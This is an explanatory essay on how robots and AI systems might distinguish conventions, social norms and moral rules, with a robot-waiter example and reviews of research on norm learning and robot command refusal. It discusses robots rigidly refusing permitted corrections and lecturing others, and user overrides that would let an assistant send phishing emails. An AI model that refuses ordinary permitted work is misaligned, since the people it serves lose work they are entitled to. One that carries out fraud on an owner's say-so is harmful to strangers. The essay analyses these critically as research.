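# Conventions, Social Norms and Moral Rules in Machine Norm Competence and AI Alignment

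## What are conventions, social norms and moral rules, and why would a machine need to tell them apart?

Norms are a group's rules about what its members may, must and must not do. This broad definition, found for instance in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, covers very different rules. People in the United States drive on the right, people in many places queue, and people nearly everywhere think it wrong to injure a stranger for no reason. Philosophers and social scientists often sort such rules into conventions, social norms and moral rules. A convention is a practice people follow because others follow it, though another practice would have worked as well. A social norm is a rule people follow provided that enough others follow it and expect them to follow it too. A moral rule is one people consider binding regardless of what others do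 or what an authority permits.

A machine that works among people encounters conventions, social norms and moral rules all at once, and nobody labels them. A robot waiter at a formal dinner, for example, serves each guest from the left, does not interrupt toasts, and does not serve guests food that will harm them, such as peanut sauce to someone with a severe peanut allergy. When nothing interferes with these rules, the robot follows all three, and an onlooker could not tell that they differ in kind. The difference becomes visible when the other waiters do something else, the host gives a contrary order, or two of the rules conflict.

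### Conventions

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis began with coordination problems, situations in which people can fit their actions together in several ways, to everyone's benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Once each expects the other to go to a particular restaurant, neither has a reason to go anywhere else.

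Serving at table has the same structure. A robot brings a plate from the left or the right, and the guest leans one way to make room for it. Both score 1 if the robot comes from the left and the guest leans right, or if the robot comes from the right and the guest leans left. Otherwise a sleeve touches the soup and both score 0. Each pair of choices that scores 1 is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that either party would do worse by switching alone.

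Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a population acts in some recurring situation that meets five conditions. Everyone conforms to the regularity, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. Finally, there is an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it. These conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

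The fifth clause captures the arbitrariness of conventions, and it has drawn objections. Tyler Burge pointed out that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as the speakers of an isolated language might. So a robot could not determine whether serving from the left is a convention by asking the guests if the side is arbitrary, because some may never have thought about it. Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree. That seems right for the serving side, since a right-handed guest can help themselves a little more easily from a dish held at their left.

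A different complaint is that the definition leaves out any "ought". Margaret Gilbert's example is a circle of friends in which the convention is to send a thank-you note after dinner, although few still do. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people see that others expect and prefer them to conform. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough to make conventions normative by nature. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, go further and call it a serious mistake to treat norms and conventions as the same kind of thing. Both sides accept that following a convention serves one's own interest so long as the others follow it, and this matters more to a designer than the dispute does.

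### Social norms

Keeping quiet during a toast is harder to explain that way. Each diner would gain a little by talking or refilling a glass while everybody else stayed silent, but if all of them did so, nobody would hear the toast. Economists call this a mixed-motive game, in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built her account of social norms on such games in *The Rules We Live By* (2006).

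On that account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (Bicchieri's "empirical expectations") and that enough others expect them to follow it ("normative expectations"). Some people must also believe that others may reward or punish them. Other people need no such incentive, because they find the expectation reasonable.

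The conditions change how a player ranks the outcomes of a game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. A person who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose expectations hold, ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting alone third and cooperating alone last. Suppose the norm follower's outcomes have the illustrative values 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order, and *q* is the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* on average, and defecting is worth *q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − *q*. The norm follower therefore cooperates when *q* is above one half and defects when it is below. In the same way, a few loud talkers can end the silence of a whole room by making the others less confident that people will stay quiet.

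On this account, social norms are hard for a machine to learn by watching, for two reasons. The first is that a social norm, unlike a convention, can exist while nobody follows it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could put them in debt by helping. They hardly ever returned favours, but the norm of returning them explains why they hid their repairs. The second is that many social norms are prohibitions, and a machine cannot directly see people refraining from something. A robot at the dinner sees people sitting quietly during the toast, but it cannot tell from the quiet alone whether speaking would give offence or whether people simply had nothing to say.

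### Moral rules

Bicchieri distinguishes moral rules by asking what people do when their expectations of others no longer hold. A person who stops telling the truth on discovering that everybody lies was following a social norm. If a rule is moral, whether other people follow it is not a good reason to obey it or to stop. In a later chapter, *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri turns this into a test of excuses. "Nobody else pays" is a fair excuse for not paying one's dues, but "All my fellow soldiers did it" does not excuse killing prisoners.

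The claim that moral rules are unconditional is about what counts as a reason, not about how people will behave. Bicchieri concedes that someone living among daily murders might resist at first, then join in, and eventually feel that the killing is justified. She also says it is debatable whether anyone can draw a sharp line between the social and the moral.

Psychologists mostly use another set of tests, which Elliot Turiel devised in the 1970s to find out whether a person who calls an act wrong is treating it as a moral matter. The interviewer asks whether the act would still be wrong if the relevant authority, such as a teacher, said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or at another time. If the person answers yes to both questions, the judgment counts as moral; if no to both, it counts as conventional. According to Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007),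 in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the tradition also holds that moral violations are typically serious and involve a victim who suffers harm, injustice or a breach of rights.

Whether people's answers really cluster in this way is disputed, but the criteria are clear enough as definitions of moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* stresses that they separate moral judgments from non-moral ones, and that a moral judgment in this sense can be false.

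Put to the three rules of the dinner, the tests give these answers:

| Rule | Lewis: is it one of several equally good ways to coordinate? | Bicchieri: does it lapse when others stop following or expecting it? | Turiel: is a breach still wrong if the host allows it, or at a dinner elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve from the left | Yes; the right would do | Yes, and people gladly switch sides | No, and it is a small matter |
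| Do not interrupt a toast | No; each diner gains by talking while the rest keep quiet | Yes | No; it is rude where people mind |
| Do not serve a guest harmful food | No | No | Yes, and it is serious |

### One word, two meanings

Lewis and Bicchieri put the serving side and the toast into different classes. Judged by Turiel's questions, both belong to a single broad class that he calls conventional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists chewing gum in class, calling the teacher by her first name and talking without raising one's hand among the usual examples of violations. Kelly and colleagues mention licking one's plate at the dinner table. Several of these look nothing like a choice between two restaurants. A pupil who calls out gets attention at the expense of those who wait, so raising one's hand is a social norm under Bicchieri's conditions.

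Bicchieri's own chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, first lists rules of etiquette as conventions, next to traffic rules. Later it reclassifies manners that have come to express respect, such as greeting an acquaintance in the street, as social norms, because people feel entitled to the greeting and resent its absence. Turiel drew more on John Searle's philosophy than on Lewis, and the literature that followed Lewis's book had almost no influence on his thinking, so it is unsurprising that he uses the word "convention" differently.

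The boundary between social norms and moral rules also depends on whose definitions are used. Turiel treats justice as part of morality, while Bicchieri counts norms of fairness and justice as social norms because their value depends on most people following them. A robot that cuts the last of the cake into equal slices is therefore following a moral rule by Turiel's definition and a social norm by Bicchieri's.

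An engineer who overlooks this can make practical mistakes. In Turiel's sense, conventional rules are rules an authority can suspend. Suppose the host tells the robot to clear the plates during the toast. An engineer following Turiel's definition would have the robot obey. But the host's order has not changed what the guests expect, and they will resent the clatter. The host also cannot safely change the serving side just by telling the robot, because guests who have not heard about the change will lean the wrong way.

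### Defer, override or learn locally

There may be no single correct way to sort norms. The overview article *Kinds of norms* (2017) recommends using several classifications and choosing among them by purpose. A designer's purpose is to decide how the machine should respond to a rule it encounters. The machine can defer to the rule by following it as it stands, override it for a stronger reason, or learn locally by finding out from the people around it what the rule requires.

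At the dinner, the kinds of norm do not each match a single choice. The robot should learn locally which side to serve from, then defer to what it has learned. It should also defer during the toast, until the guest with the allergy lifts a spoonful of peanut sauce. Then it should speak up, even if the toast is still going on. Neither the host's orders nor the other waiters' habits override the rule against harming a guest, but the robot cannot apply that rule without local knowledge of who has the allergy and what went into the sauce.

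Deferring to a social norm is not necessarily harmless, either. Bicchieri describes norms that most people privately dislike but everyone obeys, because each person mistakes everyone else's obedience for approval. A robot that deferred to such norms would make them seem even more widely approved.

Now suppose a robot's designer has treated every rule as moral. The robot learned to serve from the left, and it applies that rule everywhere, whatever anyone in authority says. At a dinner where the plates come from the right, it still serves from the left, refuses the host's correction, and perhaps reproaches the other waiters. Worse, it has no basis for ranking the rules. If silence during a toast is as binding as the guest's safety, the robot may stay silent instead of warning the guest about the sauce.

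The opposite design, which treats every rule as a convention, makes the robot more agreeable for most of the evening, and it changes sides without fuss. But it accepts "the others did it" as a sufficient reason, so if the kitchen staff habitually ignore allergy cards, it ignores them too. It also mishandles the toast. People keep to a convention because nobody gains by leaving it, so the robot doesn't expect anyone to be tempted to talk during the speech, or offended when someone does. When one guest starts talking over the speaker, it concludes that the practice has changed and brings in the dessert.

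Several research traditions work on this problem, using different vocabularies. In social robotics, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) does not use the three categories. It defines a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community both follow and demand of each other. By this definition, queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in coffee is only a common preference because people don't demand it of each other. The definition suits a robot that has to fit into a community, but read strictly, it excludes any moral rule that the community has stopped obeying.

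Researchers who simulate groups of interacting agents are more concerned with how a system of rules holds together, including "silly" rules that don't directly benefit anyone else when followed. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) explains why designers cannot simply write the rules down in advance. Norms vary between groups and change over time, and because much of the enforcement is informal, the rules that apply in practice can differ from the announced ones. Language-model alignment, the effort to make text-based AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because one model talks with people from a great many communities and applies any rule fixed in its training in all of them.

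## What must a robot represent and learn to have norm competence?

If nobody can write out a community's rules in advance, a robot needs a way to find them and a format for storing them. Malle and colleagues approached both problems through psychology. They asked how people represent, activate, learn and apply norms, abilities they together call norm competence, and turned the answers into requirements for machines. Five years earlier, *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) had listed a system of norms as one of four components of moral competence, along with moral cognition and affect, decision-making and communication.

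### Two conditions and six properties

The 2019 definition ties each norm to a context in which people must both follow it and demand that others follow it. Prevalence is how much people follow the norm, and normative demand is how strongly they insist on it. The definition leaves out sanctions, though they often result from the demand, because a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever has to punish a breach.

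A robot can behave correctly without being norm competent. For example, a robot whose arm only reaches over guests' left shoulders will serve from the left without representing any norm. To represent the norm of serving from the left, it must register that people serve from the left and that they demand this of each other. To comply with the norm, it must serve from the left because of those two facts.

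Malle and colleagues derive six properties from this definition and some preliminary experiments. Norms can be prescriptions, which give the robot a goal; permissions, which leave its current goals unchanged; or prohibitions, which stop it pursuing a goal by forbidden means. Checking every possible step against every prohibition would take far too much computation, so they suggest that a robot rely mainly on the prescriptions for its present context and ask for clarification when a goal matches none of them.

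Norms also depend heavily on context. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle describe showing people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a boardroom and a jogging path, and asking what one is supposed to do there. Of the seven prescriptions named most often for each of eight scenes, 95% were unique to one scene. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) used the top ten norms for each scene and found that 87.5% of prescriptions were unique to one scene, but only 48.8% of prohibitions. It also reports that when people were shown prescriptions from other scenes, they accepted about half of these as applying. A norm can evidently hold in a scene where nobody thinks to mention it, so the 95% figure probably overstates how specific norms are to one scene.

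In the preliminary data on prevalence, the share of participants who named a norm fell from 94% for the top norm in a scene to 21% for the eighth. These figures measure agreement about what the rules are, but they are weak evidence of how many people obey them, which is what the robot needs to estimate. Its designers would have to supply a starting value, which the robot would then adjust by watching and questioning people.

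Normative demand is also a matter of degree. English speakers can call an action "suggested" or "required", "frowned upon" or "forbidden". Demand usually rises with prevalence, but not always. People may keep insisting on a norm that fewer and fewer of them follow, or nearly everyone may follow a norm out of self-interest even though nobody insists on it much. When two norms conflict, the robot should compare how strongly each is demanded and violate the weaker one, as several algorithms already do.

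The last property is how norms are organised. Malle and colleagues propose that the norms for a context form a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge. A link between two norms would represent the probability that the same context activates both. There is little evidence for this. In the 2021 study, people tended to name widely shared norms earlier, but the correlation was modest (−0.26), and the researchers said they had no direct evidence of a network.

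### Writing the waiter's rules as numbers

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, often writes a norm as a conditional: if the context is *C*, then action *A* is obligatory. In ordinary logic, such a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so any rule about dinners, however absurd, would be true of a robot that never attended one. Malle and colleagues prefer a formula in which a deontic operator directly relates an action to a context:

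*N* = 𝔻(*A*, *C*)

The operator takes a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. Prevalence enters as uncertainty, in the form of a confidence interval around the value. With illustrative numbers, two of the robot waiter's rules might look like this:

- 𝔻(serve from the left, formal dinner) = 0.8, with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9
- 𝔻(speak, toast in progress) = 0.15, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25

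A norm's strength is its distance from 0.5, the middle of the scale. The ban on speaking (0.35 away) is slightly stronger than the rule about the serving side (0.3 away).

Using the interval for prevalence can make a robot confuse low compliance with doubt about the norm. Suppose half the guests whisper through every toast, yet all firmly agree that they shouldn't. The low compliance would widen the interval, so the robot would treat the demand as doubtful. A robot that had seen only two toasts might store the same wide interval because it lacked evidence.

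*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a revised format that defines a norm by five entries: the community, the context, the action, the force of the demand and the prevalence. Force now runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. The rule about toasts becomes (these guests, toast in progress, speak, −0.7, 0.5), which records a strong prohibition that half the guests obey. Force and prevalence can each have their own margin of uncertainty.

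A robot must recognise the context before it can apply a stored norm. It might gather enough features to identify the scene as a toast, then activate all the norms for toasts. Alternatively, single features, such as a raised glass or a person standing to speak, might each activate their own norms without the robot classifying the scene as a whole. In 2019 Malle and colleagues judged sophisticated scene understanding impossible for machines at the time. Software could classify objects but could not recognise relations such as who was doing what, in which role and where.

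That limit has largely gone for still pictures. AI models that accept images can now describe a photograph of a toast as a toast and pick out the speaker, the guests and the waiter. This ability covers much of what is needed, since the experiments used only pictures and a sentence about the viewer's role to bring norms to mind. The 2019 list of difficulties also included relations that unfold over different stretches of time. At a real dinner, for example, the robot must notice that someone is about to stand and speak, and a model that describes single photographs well may not be able to do this.

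### What people's behaviour gives away

A robot can learn norms from four kinds of evidence, and Malle and colleagues show that each has gaps. The most direct is explicit instruction, such as a sign or a remark. An instruction can convey prevalence ("everybody here does it") and demand ("you must"). But people state few of their norms, and the ones they do state leave out a lot of detail. A robot told to serve from the left still has to work out whether the rule applies to coffee, or to a guest seated against a wall.

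The behaviour of people nearby is far more plentiful, but it reveals little about prohibitions, as with the silence during the toast, and it mixes norms with desires. On a warm day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue at the ice-cream stand. Only the queuing follows a norm, while people eat ice cream because they want to. Counting how many people do each cannot separate the two. People queue in much the same way and eat in all sorts of ways, which hints that queuing is the norm, but people may also act alike for physical convenience.

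The consequences of a behavior are better evidence of a norm. Everyone at the stand would prefer to be served at once, so people who wait are giving something up and are probably following a norm. A benefit to others, as when someone holds a door open, is also evidence of a norm. But to use this evidence, an observer has to know what people want and what they would otherwise have done. Consequences would also be a poor guide to which side a waiter should serve from, because the guest gains only from the waiter's predictability and the waiter gives up nothing by keeping to the left.

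Approval and disapproval come closest to showing the demand itself. People scold someone who jumps the queue, and the strength of the scolding indicates the strength of the norm. But this evidence appears mainly when someone breaks a rule. People seldom praise ordinary compliance, and almost never praise someone for obeying a prohibition, such as the one against cheating. The four kinds of evidence therefore have overlapping gaps, which are worst for prohibitions that everyone obeys.

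### Why a robot should not start from nothing

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes behaviour, along with any rewards and punishments, and infers the reward function (the numerical goals) that would explain it. Malle and colleagues accept that it can pick up patterns specific to a context and perhaps degrees of demand. But without additions it cannot tell acts that serve the individual from acts that serve the community, which is the difference between the ice cream and the queue. It also fails when norms apply only to some people. From observing a classroom, it would infer that the teacher keeps breaking the pupils' rules. People also have to work out whom a norm covers, and *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* explores whether they infer this from statistical evidence instead of relying on a built-in bias against outsiders.

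A robot could learn norms through ordinary reinforcement learning, by trial and error, with people's approval or disapproval as the reward. But its errors could harm people, for example if it learned the norm about allergies by serving peanut sauce to someone allergic to it. It could practise in a virtual world instead, but building one that reacts as people do may be as hard as building in the norms. Algorithms that learn from observed sanctions have to wait for violations, which are rarest in the well-behaved communities where one would most like to train a robot.

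Malle and colleagues' broadest complaint is that all these methods teach a machine how to behave without giving it a representation of the norm, so it cannot state which norm it is following or detect when two norms conflict. They acknowledge that some algorithms do learn explicit norms from behaviour. Their complaint about expressing norms is weaker now that language models readily state them, but their complaint about reward functions still holds, because a single number for the best action doesn't show whether a norm, a wish or a habit made it best.

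Malle and colleagues propose a hybrid remedy. Designers would first identify the legal, moral and social norms that matter for a robot in a particular role and community, and build them in along with the contexts where each applies and how strongly each is demanded. The robot would then update these norms from all four kinds of evidence and ask for advice when necessary. Some teachers will be bad, like the users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Malle and colleagues answer that children face bad teachers too, and that the wider community has to make up for them.

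### Teaching norms through people's judgements

The team had already tested the learning half of this scheme in Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*. Participants looked at a picture of a scene and said whether each of 14 actions was allowed there. An algorithm then processed the answers of 30 people per scene, one person at a time. It used Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence.

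The algorithm stores an interval for each norm, which starts as 0 to 1. A "yes" pulls both ends towards 1 and a "no" pulls both towards 0. If each answer has a weight of 0.1, for example, a first "yes" changes the interval to 0.1–1, and a "no" after it changes the interval to 0.09–0.9. The interval narrows with each answer, whether or not people agree, and its position reflects how many said yes. In the test, the intervals converged on the human averages for both a library and a jogging path, even for actions such as running that people accept in one and reject in the other.

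Sarathy and colleagues then made the context uncertain. Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom, learning what was permitted in each. One always identified its context correctly. The other's detector became unreliable near the boardroom door, so that agent counted the same evidence partly towards both rooms. For all ten norms with data, the reliable agent's final interval contained the proportion of people who had said yes. The other agent's intervals missed it for six of the ten, though some only narrowly.

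For example, only 42% of people thought talking in the library was permitted. The reliable agent ended with an interval from 0.27 to 0.64, while the other ended with a narrower interval, from 0.57 to 0.78, that excludes 0.42. Counting evidence twice had made that agent more certain but less accurate. A robot waiter that could not quite tell a toast from the conversation before it might likewise become confident that guests may talk during speeches.

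The algorithm learned from people's answers to questions about what is allowed, although these papers present the procedure as learning from observation. It never had to work out whether people in a queue are following a norm or doing as they please. The experiments show that a machine can combine judgements that people don't fully agree on and keep contexts separate when it recognises them, but they don't address the beach problem.

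The 2020 methodology paper uses survey answers differently, as the built-in half of the hybrid. Researchers would first build a "Starting Norm Base" of the community's norms for the robot's role, drawing also on sources such as training manuals. In the paper's survey, 80 people had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do, or not allowed to do, in that scene. They named about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene and agreed less about the prohibitions. Response times in the 2021 study suggest why. People confirmed a scene's own prescriptions in about 1.1 seconds, faster than prescriptions from elsewhere, but took about 1.5 seconds to confirm its prohibitions. A scene seems to make people think of what to do there, while they seem to think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden act. Designers who ask people for their rules will therefore tend to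 miss prohibitions.

To fill such gaps, Malle and colleagues propose a Norm Learning Game, first in text and later in virtual reality. The robot proposes a plan, such as how to deliver medicine to a patient's room, and a person from the community corrects it. The robot may have mistaken the context, lacked a norm or given a norm the wrong force, and each error calls for a different correction. Efficiency is also a norm, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3, so the robot can weigh speed against politeness. The robot is penalized for violations but not rewarded for compliance, because otherwise it would keep earning rewards for every object it didn't hit. The paper presents only a design and leaves a full test to future work.

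Later studies looked at how people teach. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants trained a simulated healthcare robot by instructing it or evaluating the actions it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) report that these teachers chose between the methods based on the robot's recent performance, its progress and their growing trust in it. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) built an algorithm that accepts both kinds of teaching. Simulated teachers guided an agent to a goal across a grid of 50 coloured cells, some of them prohibited. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation helped the agent reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise.

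This agent learns a reward value for each colour. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* likewise treats a set of context-specific norms as a reward function. By the standard of the 2019 account, such an agent has learned to avoid prohibited rooms without acquiring the norm against entering them. The teaching has become more natural, but the agent lacks the explicit representation that was supposed to distinguish norm competence.

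### One scale for taboos and moral prohibitions

The representation puts the serving side, the toast and the peanut sauce on the same scale. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* provides the best evidence that such a scale exists. In four studies, English speakers ranked or rated terms such as "encouraged" and "unacceptable" by strength, and they agreed closely. Average rankings and ratings from separate samples correlated at 0.98. The final scale has five grades of prescription and five of prohibition, and the prohibitions run from "frowned upon" (4.25 out of 11) to "forbidden" (10.58). Malle suggests that even conventional and moral norms may be two prototypes on a continuum.

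In the last two studies, participants imagined joining a new community and judged how strongly it wanted people to do or avoid something. The results show that people share a vocabulary for how strongly a community demands something, but not that a norm is only a demand, because nobody asked participants whether the act would still be wrong if the community stopped minding. Malle dropped the word "taboo" after the first study because participants disagreed too much about how strong it was. Perhaps "taboo" names a kind of prohibition more than a degree of one, although he dropped "condoned" for the same reason.

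Suppose the robot waiter works at a dinner in Japan, where passing food from one pair of chopsticks to another is taboo because mourners handle cremated bones that way. The robot assigns a force of −0.95 both to passing food this way and to serving peanut sauce to a guest with a severe allergy. Normally the shared number does no harm, since the robot avoids both acts. Then the host announces that among these friends nobody minds about the chopsticks. If the robot lets the host weaken a norm with a force of −0.95, it will also serve the sauce when the host says it may. If it doesn't, it will keep refusing to pass food this way among people who don't mind.

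Learning makes this worse. Malle and colleagues want the robot to estimate demand from compliance, exhortations and the intensity of sanctions. In a household that has grown careless about allergies, all three would fall, and the robot would weaken the rule about the sauce just as it would weaken the taboo among people who had stopped caring about it. As a first approximation, they also treat demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of consequences. Once the robot has added these together, it cannot tell how much of a −0.95 came from danger to a guest and how much from everyone's disapproval. If it can keep a dumpling in peanut sauce from the guest only by taking it chopsticks to chopsticks, it has no reason to act, because both prohibitions have the same value.

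Adding up the ratings of several violations raises a separate problem. On Malle's ratings, three "frowned upon" breaches total 12.75, more than one "forbidden" act at 10.58, so a robot might serve the sauce to avoid three minor acts of rudeness. Malle leaves open whether the steps on the scale are equal, but even equal steps would not justify adding the ratings, because addition also requires a true zero. Malle also doesn't know whether the terms keep their strength across domains such as harm, sanctity and loyalty.

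A defender of the scale could fairly reply that each number measures demand in only one community and one context. A moral rule would then have the same strong value in every community and context, while the chopstick taboo would be strong in some places and absent in others. The five-part format can represent both patterns. But the 2021 study notes that no beach needs an explicit prohibition of murder, because nobody there is considering it. In the 2020 design, the robot treats an action as irrelevant to a context if it has no stored value for that action there. If designers filled the norm base only by asking people about scenes, the robot would treat murder on the beach as irrelevant.

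The pattern would also give the robot the wrong reason to comply. On the 2019 definition, a robot complies with a norm because enough people follow it and demand it of each other. That is a good reason to serve from the left, but not to keep the sauce away from a guest, who would be in just as much danger if nobody else cared.

Designers could keep the scale and add an entry recording what may change each number. For the serving side, local habit would be enough. For the toast, the robot would need evidence that people had stopped expecting silence, and for the sauce, only facts about the guest and the ingredients would count. In the hybrid approach, designers could include these entries in the norms they build in. But someone would still have to decide which norms to protect, and a norm's position on the scale of demand doesn't determine whether it should be protected.

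## When should a robot refuse a command, and what kind of norm justifies the refusal?

Protecting a norm matters most when somebody orders the robot to break it. Obedience is still a reasonable default, since a robot is meant to be useful and the person giving the order often has information it lacks. A designer therefore needs a procedure that accepts most commands, refuses a few and records the reason for each refusal. That reason determines what could change the robot's answer. If the robot refuses because its battery is low, recharging may be enough, but in other cases nothing the speaker says should change the answer.

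### Five checks before saying yes

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, proposed such a procedure and built an early version of it into the software of a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Before it accepts a command to do *X*, the robot should consider five things:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do *X*?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do *X*?
3. Priority and timing: can it do *X* right now?
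4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do *X* for this speaker?
5. Permissibility: would doing *X* violate a normative principle?

Only the last two checks concern norms. The program combines them in one rule:

obl(*robot*, *X*) ∧ ¬per(*robot*, ¬*X*) ⇒ goal(*robot*, *X*)

The robot adopts *X* as a goal if it has an obligation to do *X* and no permission not to. Obligations come from roles. The robot is obliged to do what its supervisor wants, except that only an administrator may set certain goals. In this prototype, the only principle that permits refusal is that nobody has to do *X* if it might harm any agent, including the robot.

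In the demonstration, a person tells the Nao, standing at the edge of a surface, to walk forward. The robot knows how to walk, the speaker has the authority to ask, and the robot has no reason yet to think that walking is dangerous, so it adopts the goal. Its walking routine then switches on the sonar, detects nothing to step on and fails. The robot apologises and says that there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the command, the robot already believes that there is no support ahead, so it infers that walking might harm it, rejects the goal and objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, which counts as an exception to the safety rule, and the robot obeys the next command to walk.

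The robot gave two kinds of refusal at the same edge. The first was a report of failure, and only the second rested on a norm. Repeating the order did not overcome the second refusal, because the speaker's authority was never in question. The promise did, by changing what the robot believed about the danger, which is how a rule against harm ought to work. But the robot took the promise on trust, so a malicious speaker could have used a false one to make it go over the edge.

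The role check is easy to underestimate. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a stranger down the street when asked, and another that leaves its post in a care home's common area at a resident's request. In a third example, a contractor asks for one more plank, and the robot tears it off the neighbour's fence. The contractor is entitled to give the robot orders but not to give away the neighbour's fence, so a speaker can pass the fourth check with a command that fails the fifth.

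### Ten refusals and their grounds

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses ten cases in which a machine doesn't do as its user asks. The table sorts them by the reason for refusal, and its last column shows whether the user may overrule the machine under the paper's rules.

| Ground | Case | May the user overrule the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
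| Inability | An assistant can't fetch a sandwich because its battery is empty | No |
| Inability | An assistant can't make a sandwich because there is no food in the house | No |
| Role convention | A cleaning robot leaves a spill to the robot whose turn it is to clean that floor | In an emergency |
| Law | A taxi refuses an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
| Law | A taxi refuses an illegal U-turn to a passenger who needs to reach a hospital | Yes |
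| Moral rule protecting others | A nurse robot leaves a request for water to help a patient with signs of cardiac arrest | No |
| Moral rule protecting others | An assistant won't send phishing emails | Yes |
| Moral rule protecting the user | A robot guide dog won't lead its blind owner in front of a car that is running a red light | No in the discussion, yes in the summary table |
| Moral rule protecting the user | An assistant won't bring a beer to an alcoholic | Yes |
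| Protection of property | A taxi won't drive off-road because the trip would damage it | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues instead group the guide dog and nurse cases with the empty battery and empty fridge cases, as refusals with an "objective" justification, meaning that evidence shows the refusal to be necessary. This grouping hides a norm. An empty battery stops a robot whatever anyone thinks it ought to do, but the guide dog is able to cross. The speeding car is a reason to stay put only because the dog should not lead its owner into danger.

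The norm behind the cleaning robot's refusal is closest to a convention in Lewis's sense. Either robot could clean the floor, and the schedule only ensures that exactly one of them turns up. Changing the schedule is enough to change the robot's answer.

### Who may overrule the robot?

Slavkovik and colleagues set conditions for refusing responsibly, because a machine that ignored every request would be easy to build. The machine should be able to detect which commands are worth questioning, since checking every command would slow it down. It should give reasons that justify the refusal, and in at least some situations people should make the final decision.

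How a machine should justify refusing a command depends on why it refuses. If it can't do the task, it should report what it tried and what happened. A refusal on grounds of safety needs a safety analysis, and one on grounds of efficiency needs an account of who is responsible for what. If the machine appeals to a norm, it should name the norm and explain why it exists. A user who wants to overrule the machine must show that they have the authority and accept liability. If the refusal is based on a norm, they must also understand which norm they are breaking and argue their case with the machine. These requirements come from a position paper, and the architecture to implement them is still future work.

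The rules about overruling are the weakest part of the proposal. They let users overrule any refusal based on ethics, law or good manners, but no refusal that protects people nearby, because those people can't consent to the risk as the operator can. People who receive phishing emails haven't consented either, yet the assistant's owner could have the emails sent by accepting liability. Liability determines who pays afterwards but doesn't prevent the fraud. By Turiel's test, a rule that somebody in charge can suspend is a convention, so the proposal treats the rule against defrauding strangers as a convention.

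The paper gives two answers on whether an owner can overrule a guide dog's refusal, because the case falls into two of its categories. The discussion includes it among cases of direct serious harm, where the operator should have no choice, but the summary table lets users overrule refusals that protect only themselves. The paper also requires that users understand what they are overruling, but only for norms. Applying that requirement here would settle the matter, because an owner who says "go" without knowing about the car hasn't accepted the risk, and hardly anyone who knew about the car would insist.

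A better test would be who bears the harm and whether that person has knowingly accepted it. The paper discusses a medical robot that objects to a risky operation as a case of protecting the user. By this test, the surgeon couldn't simply overrule the robot, because the patient bears the risk.

### A benchmark for disobedience

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested whether a robot can learn when to refuse. Their simulator, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, gives a robot a series of safe and risky commands. The robot receives a noisy estimate of each command's risk, along with the simulated person's trust, mood and personality. It can comply, propose an alternative, or ask for clarification, which halves the noise in the risk estimate each time. It can also refuse plainly, with a neutral explanation, with empathy, or "constructively", by offering something safer.

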